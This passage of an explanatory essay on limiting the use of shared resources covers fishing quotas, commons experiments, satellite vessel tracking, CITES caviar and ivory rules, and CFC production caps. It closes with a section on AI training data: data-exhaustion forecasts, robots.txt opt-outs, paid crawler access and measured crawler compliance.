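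Discarding is harder to detect. A crew with quota for ten tonnes earns most by filling it with the fish that fetch the best price, so it may throw back smaller ones, most of which die. In a fishery for several species, a crew that has used up its cod quota cannot always avoid cod while fishing for haddock, and must then lease more quota, stop fishing or dump the cod. A race to catch fish also causes discarding, because crews have no time to avoid unwanted fish. Individual quotas may therefore reduce one kind of waste and increase another. In its groundfish fishery, British Columbia put an observer or cameras on every boat and counted discarded fish against the quota. That is expensive, and governments with less money or less control over their fleets have rarely done the same.

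### Agreements among the users themselves

Individual quotas need a government to allocate them and punish violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fishing villages and irrigation systems whose users had made and enforced their own rules. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested in a laboratory whether people sharing a resource could limit their own use, and whether they needed penalties to do it.

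Eight people at a time received tokens each round and divided them between two investments. The first paid a fixed 5 cents for each token. The second was the shared resource, where the return on each token fell as the group put in more. If X is the total number of tokens placed there, each one paid 23 − 0.25X cents. The group's gain compared with the safe investment was therefore

(18 − 0.25X)X

The group's gain is largest, at 324 cents, when the players put in 36 tokens in total. But a player who adds a token bears only part of the fall in everyone's return. If all eight players act in their own interest, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group's gain falls to 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain is zero, which is Gordon's open-access result.

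The table gives average gains as a percentage of the maximum when each player had 25 tokens a round. In some versions players could talk, once or repeatedly, but nothing enforced their promises. In others they could pay a fee to fine another player, and the last column shows gains after subtracting fees and fines.

| What the players could do | Gain | Gain after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
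| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then choose to have no fines | 56% | 56% |
| Talk once, then choose a system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could neither talk nor fine each other did worse than predicted for purely selfish players. Allowing fines without talk lowered results further, because players fined each other too often, sometimes in revenge against whoever had fined them. Talking more than doubled the gain, although promises were not binding. Groups that agreed on a plan and then chose their own penalties did best, and they seldom had to use the penalties. These groups were self-selected, so they may have been more cooperative from the start.

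Ostrom and others later ran an experiment in which players moved around a screen collecting tokens that grew back, as a fish stock does. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that the group again did better when players could talk. Other researchers have since found that fines added nothing once people could talk, so it is uncertain how much penalties contribute.

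The whaling governments talked every year and still destroyed the stocks, but the whalers had false catch figures and large debts. In the laboratory experiments, all players learned the true total after every round, no newcomer could join, and nobody had a ship to pay for. The experiments support self-government in places like a fishing village, where people can watch one another's boats, but they are weaker evidence for agreements among distant governments or rival companies.

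### Counting boats from space

In most fisheries nobody can watch every boat, so illegal and unreported catches have to be estimated. The best-known estimate is still *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (2009), by David Agnew and colleagues. They combined studies of particular fisheries and regions, and put these catches at between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year in the early 2000s, when the reported catch from the sea was about 80 million. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate to fisheries they could not study. The figures are also more than twenty years old.

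Many larger ships broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and the non-profit Global Fishing Watch has used these signals to map fishing since the 2010s. But a crew can switch the device off, and many boats don't have one. To find the missing vessels, Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used European satellite images from 2017 to 2021. Radar images show metal ships at night and through cloud. According to Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024), the researchers trained neural networks to find and classify vessels in the images. They then checked whether any ship had been broadcasting from the same place at the same time.

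Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels had no matching public signal, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy ships. The images covered about 15% of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place, according to a news report republished by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. Public signals suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but the images showed that seven out of ten fishing vessels were in Asian waters, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden*.

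Untracked boats may be fishing legally, because many countries don't require a tracking device and some track their fleets with private systems that the public cannot see. The study measures how much fishing outsiders can check, not how much is illegal.

Two later papers in *Science* used similar images to study protected areas. In *Global Patterns and Drivers of Untracked Industrial Fishing in Coastal Marine Protected Areas* (2025), Raphael Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal areas they examined, and about two-thirds of the vessels were untracked. But many of these areas allow fishing. In *Little-to-No Industrial Fishing Occurs in Fully and Highly Protected Marine Areas* (2025), Jennifer Raynor and colleagues studied areas that ban all or nearly all fishing, and found very few vessels.

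Satellites help governments enforce a closure much more than a quota. Any trawler fishing in a closed area is suspicious, but a radar image can't show whether a trawler in an open area has caught ten tonnes or a hundred. To measure the catch, governments still depend on observers, cameras and inspectors in port.

### A moratorium before the first catch

About 2.8 million square kilometres of the Arctic Ocean lie beyond the 200-mile zones of the surrounding countries and belong to no one. Ice used to cover this area all year, but by the 2010s up to 40% of it was open water in some summers. Fishing ships could have reached it, although nobody knew whether it held any fish worth catching.

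Governments had recently seen a fishery collapse in international waters. In the 1980s trawlers from several countries began fishing for pollock in a patch of the Bering Sea outside the American and Soviet zones. They reported catching over a million tonnes a year at the peak, and by 1992 almost nothing was left. In 1994 the countries involved signed a treaty to manage the fishery, but the pollock have not recovered enough for it to reopen.

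In October 2018 nine countries and the European Union signed an agreement not to let their ships fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean until they had enough scientific knowledge to manage a fishery and rules for managing it. The countries were Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They and the European Union also agreed to run a joint research programme and to permit exploratory fishing only on a small scale and under common rules. The agreement took effect in June 2021.

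Negotiators had fewer obstacles here than in the Antarctic or Newfoundland. No company had ships that would stand idle, and no town depended on the catch. They did not have to estimate a stock or argue over percentages, which had occupied the whaling countries for more than three years. Nobody knew who would gain most from a future fishery, so no government had a share to defend. The agreement included both the Arctic coastal countries and those with the largest distant-water fleets, such as China, Japan and South Korea. Because the limit is zero, a single fishing ship without a permit is enough to reveal a violation.

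The same circumstances make it hard to tell how well the agreement works. None of the parties was fishing in the area when they agreed to the ban, much of the area is still frozen for most of the year, and the agreement does not bind ships from other countries. If the research finds a valuable stock, the parties will have to argue over how to share it, which they have so far avoided. The ban lasts until 2037 and then renews automatically every five years unless a party objects.

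## 1987 to 2026: limits on trade and on production

Few governments can afford to watch every fishing boat or guard every herd, so some limits apply later, when goods cross a border or leave a factory. A customs officer can refuse a tin of caviar even if nobody saw the fish being caught, and a few factories are easier to inspect than thousands of hunters. But these limits don't cover goods that never reach a border or a factory.

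Most border limits on wildlife come under CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, which took effect in 1975. Its members ban commercial trade in the species on Appendix I, those closest to extinction. For Appendix II species, an exporter needs a permit from its own government, which must first find that the export will not endanger the species. If a government issues permits carelessly, a committee of member governments can recommend that everyone stop buying from it. CITES does not regulate sales within a country.

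### Export quotas for caviar

Sturgeon come close to the worst case in Clark's theory of profitable extinction. A female beluga sturgeon takes about 15 years to mature, and the fish gather in rivers to spawn, where they are easy to net. Their eggs are also valuable. *Testing the Effectiveness of an International Conservation Agreement* (Doukakis, Pikitch and colleagues, 2012) gives prices of $114 to $195 an ounce for beluga caviar bought for the study in and around New York. Until 1991 the Soviet Union and Iran controlled fishing in the Caspian Sea, the source of most wild caviar. After the Soviet Union broke up, five countries shared the coast and poaching grew quickly.

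In 1997 CITES members agreed to regulate trade in all 27 species of sturgeon and paddlefish, most of them under Appendix II. Countries sharing a stock had to agree every year on how much to catch and export, and justify those amounts with scientific data. The CITES secretariat then published the export quotas, and importing countries were supposed to refuse anything above them. If the countries sharing a stock failed to agree, their quota was zero. By contrast, when members of the whaling commission failed to agree in 1964, the Antarctic was left with no official limit.

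CITES introduced an international labelling system in 2000, according to EcoWatch. A code on each tin identifies the species, country of origin, year of harvest, processing plant and batch, and whether the fish was wild or farmed. The label has to break when someone opens the tin, so that nobody can refill it.

CITES also suspended trade twice. In 2001 its officials estimated that poachers in the former Soviet republics were catching ten to twelve times as much sturgeon as legal crews. Under threat of a trade ban, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Russia stopped fishing for the rest of the year, and exports resumed in 2002. In January 2006 the secretariat refused to publish quotas for shared wild stocks because the countries that fished them had not shown that their catches were sustainable. It made an exception for Iran a few months later and published lower quotas for the others in 2007. Today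 only farmed caviar can be legally traded internationally, according to Leibniz-IZW's *Half of tested sturgeon products such as caviar from Europe are illegal*.

These measures could not stop poachers from selling within their own countries, and Russia had a large domestic market. Doukakis and colleagues note that most of the commercially traded species were critically endangered by 2012 and their status had generally not improved since 1997.

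### Testing what is in the tin

Few people can tell the species of a sturgeon from its eggs, so researchers test the DNA. A survey of caviar sold in the New York area in 1995 and 1996 found that 19% of 95 samples were labelled as the wrong species. Doukakis and colleagues repeated the survey in 2006 and 2008 and found nine of 90 mislabelled, or 10%. One tin of "Caspian Sea Black Caviar" contained northern pike eggs. All nine mislabelled samples were among the 49 bought online, and the 41 from shops were correctly labelled.

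The researchers credit CITES and American border checks with at least part of the improvement. But the samples are small, and two surveys of an unchanged market would differ by this much about one time in twelve. Caviar labeled with the correct species can also be illegal. One tin of genuine beluga carried a 2006 harvest date, although the United States had banned beluga imports in 2005. The survey's DNA test also could not distinguish wild fish from farmed ones, which became crucial once countries could legally trade only farmed caviar.

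A later survey solved this problem by also measuring isotopes, heavier and lighter forms of the same element. Their proportions in a fish's flesh and eggs reflect the water it lived in and the food it ate. The researchers tested 149 samples of caviar and sturgeon meat from Bulgaria, Romania, Serbia and Ukraine, including five that the authorities had seized. ZME Science's *Half of the caviar in Europe is illegal* reports that 21% of the samples came from wild sturgeon. *The International Caviar Market Is Rife with Fraud* (Weiss, 2023) reports that 29% broke the rules protecting endangered species.

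The figure of one half also covers other offences, such as misleading customers. According to Down To Earth's *Researchers found international market flouted CITES and EU wildlife regulations, other laws*, three samples of Romanian "sturgeon soup" were actually catfish and Nile perch. The survey also concentrated on countries near the last wild sturgeon of the Danube and the Black Sea, so it doesn't show that half of all European caviar is illegal.

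Sturgeon farming lowers the price of caviar, which makes poaching less profitable, but it also fills shops with legal tins among which poachers can hide wild eggs. Most of the debate among economists over which effect is stronger has been about ivory.

### The ivory ban and two exceptions

CITES tried export quotas for ivory in 1986, but African governments chose their own quotas and traders passed off poached tusks as legal. In 1989 CITES members banned international trade in African ivory. Poaching slowed for several years and many elephant populations recovered, but by the mid-1990s poaching was rising again. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe had healthy herds and wanted to sell their stored tusks, which came from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed for control.

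CITES allowed one sale of ivory to Japan in 1999. Nobody had been counting poached elephants systematically, so nobody could tell how the sale affected poaching. CITES then set up Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), a programme in which field staff at 79 sites in Africa and Asia record the carcasses they find. In July 2008 CITES approved another sale, with South Africa as a fourth seller and China as a second buyer. China bought 62 tonnes that autumn and Japan bought 45.

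Supporters expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, set that effect against two others. Legal ivory can hide illegal ivory, as when Chinese dealers kept the identity cards of carvings they had sold and used them for smuggled pieces. Seeing ivory on sale may also persuade more people that buying it is acceptable. In simplified form, their equation for the change in illegal supply is

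L × [bd − (1 − a)s] / (s + d)

Here L is the amount of legal ivory sold, and s and d measure how strongly illegal supply and demand respond to price. For each tonne of legal ivory, a is the new demand for illegal ivory, and b is the extra illegal ivory that suppliers offer at the same price because it is easier to hide.

Suppose governments sell 100 tonnes and s and d are equal. If a and b are zero, illegal supply falls by only 50 tonnes, because the lower price attracts other buyers. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.6 (invented figures), illegal supply rises by 20 tonnes. The illegal price falls in both cases, so a lower price after a legal sale would not prove that poaching had declined.

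### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Hsiang and Sekar measured poaching at each site as the share of elephants found dead that poachers had killed. A count of poached elephants would rise if there were more elephants or if rangers searched harder, but the share should stay about the same because either change affects all carcasses. They compared each site with its own average, using 562 yearly figures from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013.

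The average share was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from 2008 onwards. After allowing for trends, they estimated a sudden rise of 0.13 in 2008. At an average site, this was equivalent to an increase from about 7 poached carcasses a year to 11.6, or 66%. They also used seizures to estimate that smuggling out of Africa rose by 71%, although customs officers seize more when they search more.

CITES's technical advisers rejected the study in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They argued that poaching had been climbing since 2006 with no abrupt change in 2008, and that the study had wrongly given sites with few carcasses the same weight as sites with many. They also suggested other causes of the rise, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and a nine-year moratorium on further sales by the same four countries.

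In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), Hsiang and Sekar answered that shipping costs were unusually high in 2008 and that CITES had agreed on the moratorium in 2007. They found no similar jump in Chinese purchases of gold, diamonds or jewellery, or in the poaching figures they could find for rhinos, tigers and leopards.

Their answers on rival causes are fairly convincing, but the statistical objection is harder to dismiss. *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, found the jump only at small sites. At seven large sites, which accounted for just over half of all poached carcasses, poaching continued its earlier rise. At a site with three carcasses, changing the recorded cause of one death can raise the share poached from a third to two-thirds. Nearly 1,000 carcasses were found in 2008, and reclassifying seven at the smallest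 sites was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. Rangers may have changed how they classified deaths, because the programme had received a large grant that could pay for training.

In a 2019 revision, Hsiang and Sekar weighted each site by its average number of carcasses and again found a jump of 0.13. They had left out a few site-years with extraordinary numbers of natural deaths, including two Kenyan sites during the 2009 drought. The result therefore depends on technical choices that economists still disagree about.

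Do and colleagues also examined 4,873 records of raw ivory prices and saw no marked change in 2008 in either China or Africa. The Chinese price is weak evidence, since extra demand would raise it and easier smuggling would lower it. But poachers would presumably have needed a higher price, or less risk of arrest, to kill many more elephants. *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a 10% higher price increases the supply of illegal ivory by about 4%. If that held for very large changes, the price would have had to more than triple to increase poaching by 66%.

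Another weakness is that Hsiang and Sekar had only yearly figures, so they couldn't check whether poaching rose before or after CITES announced the sale in July. They asked for monthly data, but CITES refused because of its agreements with the countries that collected it.

So the evidence that the sale caused a jump in poaching is suggestive at best. The evidence that it achieved its purpose is even weaker, because both sides' figures show more poaching in the years that followed. In 2010 CITES rejected requests from Tanzania and Zambia to sell their ivory stocks, and at the end of 2017 China closed its legal domestic market, which made illegal ivory there harder to pass off as legal.

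### Capping factories to protect the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are manufactured gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They were plentiful in the late 1980s, when factories made about a million tonnes a year and could have made more. But CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and help destroy it. Governments capped production to protect the atmosphere, into which anyone could release the gases for free, much as anyone could once fish the open sea.

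The 1987 Montreal Protocol froze industrial countries' production of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and required them to halve it within about ten years. Later amendments required them to end nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze output in 1999, halve it by 2005 and stop by 2010. The protocol also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so it covered countries without factories too.

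Like the blue whale unit, which combined several species, the protocol's caps combined several gases into one total. Each gas counted according to how much ozone a tonne of it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. A company could make more of one gas by making less of another. Because the weights measured damage to the ozone layer, rather than oil as in the whale unit, such a swap left the total damage roughly the same.

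Governments divided the caps among very few companies. The United States gave its five CFC makers allowances based on their 1986 output and let them trade the allowances. Scarcity raised the price of CFCs, and from 1990 a tax took part of the windfall. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which they could sell to the same customers.

To keep production from moving to countries outside the protocol, members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also banned imports of those countries' refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Countries outside the protocol could still make CFCs, but they had fewer places to sell them as more countries joined. The fur seal treaty had similarly closed its members' markets to outsiders.

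China and India at first refused to join because they would have had to buy expensive substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 members created a fund, financed by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. Both countries then joined, and eventually every country in the United Nations did. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China 150 million dollars to close its CFC production by 2010.

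The different deadlines gave smugglers an opportunity. In the mid-1990s factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally, while American and European buyers paid high prices for what remained. Trade in recycled CFCs was legal, so smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, just as ivory dealers passed off poached tusks as legal stock. Members responded in 1997 by agreeing to license all imports and exports.

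### New CFC-11 in the air

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012.

They worked this out from how fast the gas was disappearing. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly a fiftieth of the CFC-11 each year, and so

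emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount / 50

The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 48,000 tonnes in a year, emissions were 52,000 tonnes, and if it later falls by only 35,000, emissions have risen to 65,000. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFC-11, but that leakage should shrink as they wear out. Changes in air circulation could have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase. Even so, Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

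To find the source, another team used monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations rose sharply when polluted air passed over. The team simulated the winds and calculated which pattern of emissions would produce the recorded peaks. Eastern China emitted about 6,400 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012 and 13,400 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2017, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

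*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) estimates the increase at 7,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000. It places most of this around Shandong and Hebei and attributes at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China. As Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* notes, nobody has located the source of all the rest. Many parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect such emissions.

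The air measurements could not identify a factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, to make insulating foam.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008 to 2012 average. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below their earlier level. The Chinese government had inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Publicity probably helped too, but it may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of two related chemicals, one of them the raw material for CFC-11, had begun to drop one or two years earlier, which suggests that some producers cut back before the scandal broke in May 2018.

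The illegal gas probably did not substantially delay the ozone layer's recovery, although much of it remains in foam and will leak for decades. The amount in eastern China may be up to 112,000 tonnes greater than before 2013.

Another gap is that the protocol still allows factories to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that unreported production of this kind has grown. Carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, has a similar exemption. According to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, the region was still releasing about 7,600 tonnes of it a year.

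### How cheating came to light

| Limit | Evidence of cheating | What the evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caviar export quotas | DNA and isotopes in products on sale | Sales to buyers whom researchers cannot reach |
| Ivory trade ban | Elephant carcasses and seized tusks | Carcasses nobody finds and shipments nobody stops |
| CFC production caps | Concentrations in the air | Gas still sealed in foam, and the factory that made it |

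Of the three, air measurements give the most complete picture because they include gas from every source, reported or not. Montzka and colleagues detected an increase equal to only about 1% of what the world's factories had made each year in the late 1980s. Detecting it took them about five years, whereas Soviet whalers' false reports went publicly uncorrected for more than four decades.

The caviar researchers bought tins in shops and the CFC researchers sampled the air in a neighbouring country, so they also didn't need permission from the people they were checking. Elephant monitoring depends on staff inside the countries concerned, and Hsiang and Sekar could not get the monthly figures that might have settled part of their dispute. Seizure counts are weaker evidence still, since an increase can mean either more smuggling or better policing.

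Governments can act on air measurements because CFC-11 has almost no natural source and spreads around the world. Few other goods can be detected this way. A cap on making advanced chips would, like the CFC caps, apply to only a few companies, but air measurements can't detect smuggled chips, so investigators have to look for them through seizures, sales records and inspections.

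## 2019 to 2026: limits on taking training data

Copying web pages is harder to control than smuggling chips, which customs officers can seize. Anyone can copy a page in a fraction of a second, and the only trace may be a line in the site's log. AI developers do most of this copying with crawlers, programs that open a page, save it and follow its links to other pages. They can run their own crawlers or start from Common Crawl, an archive of hundreds of billions of pages that a non-profit organisation has been building since 2008. They then remove duplicates, spam and other poor text, and measure what remains in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A token of English is about 0.8 words.

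Copying a page doesn't use it up, so developers can train every new model on the same page. But larger models need more text, and it will run short when a single model needs all the usable text there is.

### How long the text will last

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast when training data would run out, and they revised the forecast in 2024. They started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per average page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

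They judged only 10 to 40% of this text good enough to use. But a model can train on the same text several times before it stops learning much, so they counted repeats as multiplying the usable text by up to five. With both adjustments, the stock came to about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest known datasets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The researchers combined this trend with a projection in which growth slows after 2030 as computing power becomes harder to add. They concluded that a single dataset would be as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

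A short formula gives nearly the same answer. If S is the stock, D the largest dataset today and g the yearly growth factor, the number of years left is

ln(S/D) / ln(g)

The table starts from Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens and released in April 2024.

| Usable stock, in tokens | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2.2 years (2026) | 4.7 years (2028–29) |
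| 400 trillion | 3.7 years (2028) | 8.1 years (2032) |
| 1,600 trillion | 5.3 years (2029) | 11.5 years (2035) |

At the faster growth rate, four times as much text lasts only 1.6 years longer, so the forecast spans just six years even though estimates of the stock differ by a factor of sixteen. Slower growth would delay exhaustion much more than a larger stock would. After the date of exhaustion, developers can still train on all 400 trillion tokens, but they can't find more.

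One later dataset fits the trend. Alibaba reported in April 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. But that total included text that older models had generated or extracted from PDF files, so the use of ordinary web text grew more slowly. The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their datasets.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other data before the text ran out, so they did not predict that progress would stop when it did. They looked at several kinds of data. Paying people to write more would cost too much, because ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Using private messages and closed social networks would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but would seriously harm privacy.

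Machine-generated text is far more plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024. Models trained repeatedly on such text tend to become repetitive and unrealistic, but training on it works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have since relied on this heavily, and OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) improved by practising on such problems. Web text is no longer the main constraint on those skills, but it still matters for recent events and for subjects where no program can check the answers.

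### Owners withdraw their text

The forecast assumed that developers could keep collecting whatever was public. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public datasets drawn from Common Crawl. They examined the nearly 4,000 web domains that supplied the most text and another 10,000 chosen at random from those present in all three datasets. For each domain, they collected monthly copies, from January 2016 to April 2024, of its terms of service and its robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. They counted a domain's text as restricted if robots.txt completely barred the crawler of at least one of several AI developers or web archives.

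The share of text in the three datasets that was restricted rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% in April 2024. Within a year, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% among the largest sources, and from 3% to nearly 45% for news sites. OpenAI had introduced a named crawler, GPTBot, in the summer of 2023, which site owners could block. Terms of service were stricter still, prohibiting crawling or use in AI for 45% of C4.

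These figures overstate how much text any one developer lost. In the largest C4 sources, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3%, Google's AI products from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. The datasets also didn't shrink, since a new robots.txt doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

The newest comparable audit, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), covered far more sites, checking 3.4 million in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. The Czech figure was high because Shoptet, which hosts online shops, had added an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files by default a few weeks earlier. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. Opt-outs covered 60 to 95% of a company's sites when they were on by default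 and at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on.

Popular sites are much more restrictive. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covers the 10,000 most visited sites, and Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reports a survey of 100 leading British and American news sites.

| Sample | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
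| Three datasets, April 2024 | Text from domains barring at least one AI organisation | 5–7% |
| Their largest sources, April 2024 | The same | 20–33% |
| All listed sites in five countries, October 2026 | Sites opting out of AI training | 0.7–3.8% |
| 10,000 most visited sites, November 2026 | Sites barring GPTBot, where robots.txt was readable | 16.8% |
| 100 leading news sites, January 2026 | Sites barring at least one training crawler | 79% |

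The rows count different things, so they don't form a trend, but they show that the owners of the most valuable text have withdrawn it much more often than everyone else. Lawenda's figures are probably too low, because he drew his lists of sites from Common Crawl, and sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear on them. In Slovakia, a random sample of all registered domains had an opt-out rate of 4.3%, compared with 2.9% for his list.

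Withdrawal may also lower the quality of the remaining data. According to Lawenda, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

### From polite requests to paid access

A crawler that follows the robots.txt standard, which dates from 1994, fetches that file first when it visits a site. It finds the rules addressed to it by name or to all crawlers, and skips the pages they list. The server doesn't enforce these rules. Site owners also have to know the name of every crawler they want to single out, and they can allow a page for search but refuse it for training only if the company has a separate crawler or setting for each purpose. Google's main crawler serves both its search engine and some of its AI products. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites an estimate by Cloudflare,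 which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, that Google supplies about 88% of the visits sites receive through links from search engines and AI products. Few owners can therefore block its crawler without losing much of that traffic.

In the European Union, an opt-out has legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis without permission or payment, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. The company then needs permission, usually through a licence. For online material, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of a suitable reservation, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to detect and respect such reservations.

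What counts as machine-readable is unsettled. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a sentence in ordinary language might be enough, since software can now read it. In December 2025 the appeal court called the question disputed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not ruled by October 2026. A court in Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file barring only some AI crawlers was insufficient. Courts will also have to decide whether a default like Shoptet's expresses the choice of the shop owner, who may never have seen it.

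Some owners instead limit the speed of copying, using a line in robots.txt to ask crawlers to wait between pages. This resembles a limit on fishing effort more than a catch limit, because it slows the crawler without capping the total. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, found such a line on 1,373 of 8,419 sites in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), and the most common delay was ten seconds. At that pace, a crawler can collect 8,640 pages a day and would need almost four months to copy a site with a million pages. Owners can enforce a limit by having the server refuse requests that come too fast, although a crawler can get around this by spreading its requests over many internet addresses.

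Since July 2025 Cloudflare has been testing a system that charges crawlers for access to web pages. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with a price. If the crawler's operator pays, Cloudflare collects the money for the site; otherwise the crawler doesn't get the page. A year later Cloudflare began experimenting with paying sites when their text appears in an AI's answer, because the number of pages fetched had turned out to be a poor measure of their value. It also announced that from 15 September 2026 new sites would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising.

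Chowdhury has designed an open alternative that any site could run on its own server. His sample price list includes a charge of $0.002 for each page a crawler takes for training. At that price, copying all 250 billion pages in Google's index once would cost $500 million, which would be affordable for the largest companies but not for a university.

The biggest content owners negotiate licences directly. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay News Corp a reported $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. These deals provide high-quality data but little volume. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, licenses more than 83 million questions and answers. Even at 500 tokens each, they would make up less than 0.3% of Llama 3's training data.

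American law gives copyright owners less to bargain with. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

### Do crawlers obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested this on a busy website belonging to their university. They installed four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first was the site's normal file, and the second specified a 30-second wait between pages. The third disallowed most crawlers from all but one section, and the fourth disallowed most of them from the whole site. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that complied or, for the delay, the share of gaps between requests that did.

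| Crawler | Operator and purpose | 30-second delay | One section only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, pages for users' questions | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | 93% | 90% | 20% |
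| Applebot | Apple, AI search | 84% | 44% | 4% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that crawlers obey strict rules less often than mild ones. That holds for all crawlers combined, but those collecting training data, as a group, complied best with the complete ban. The high scores for the delay also overstate obedience, because many crawlers visited so rarely that they would have complied anyway. The experiment covered only one site and only crawlers that gave a name, and some of those may have been impostors using a well-known crawler's name.

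TollBit's figures look worse, but the company sells publishers tools for charging crawlers, so it benefits from reports of poor compliance. It found that 30% of page requests by AI crawlers in late 2025 went against robots.txt, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The figure was 42% for ChatGPT-User, which obeyed the complete ban in the university's test. OpenAI states in its documentation that the file may not apply to this crawler because a person has asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Perplexity takes a similar position, while Anthropic promises that all its crawlers will obey the file. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after claiming to have stopped, PPC Land reports.

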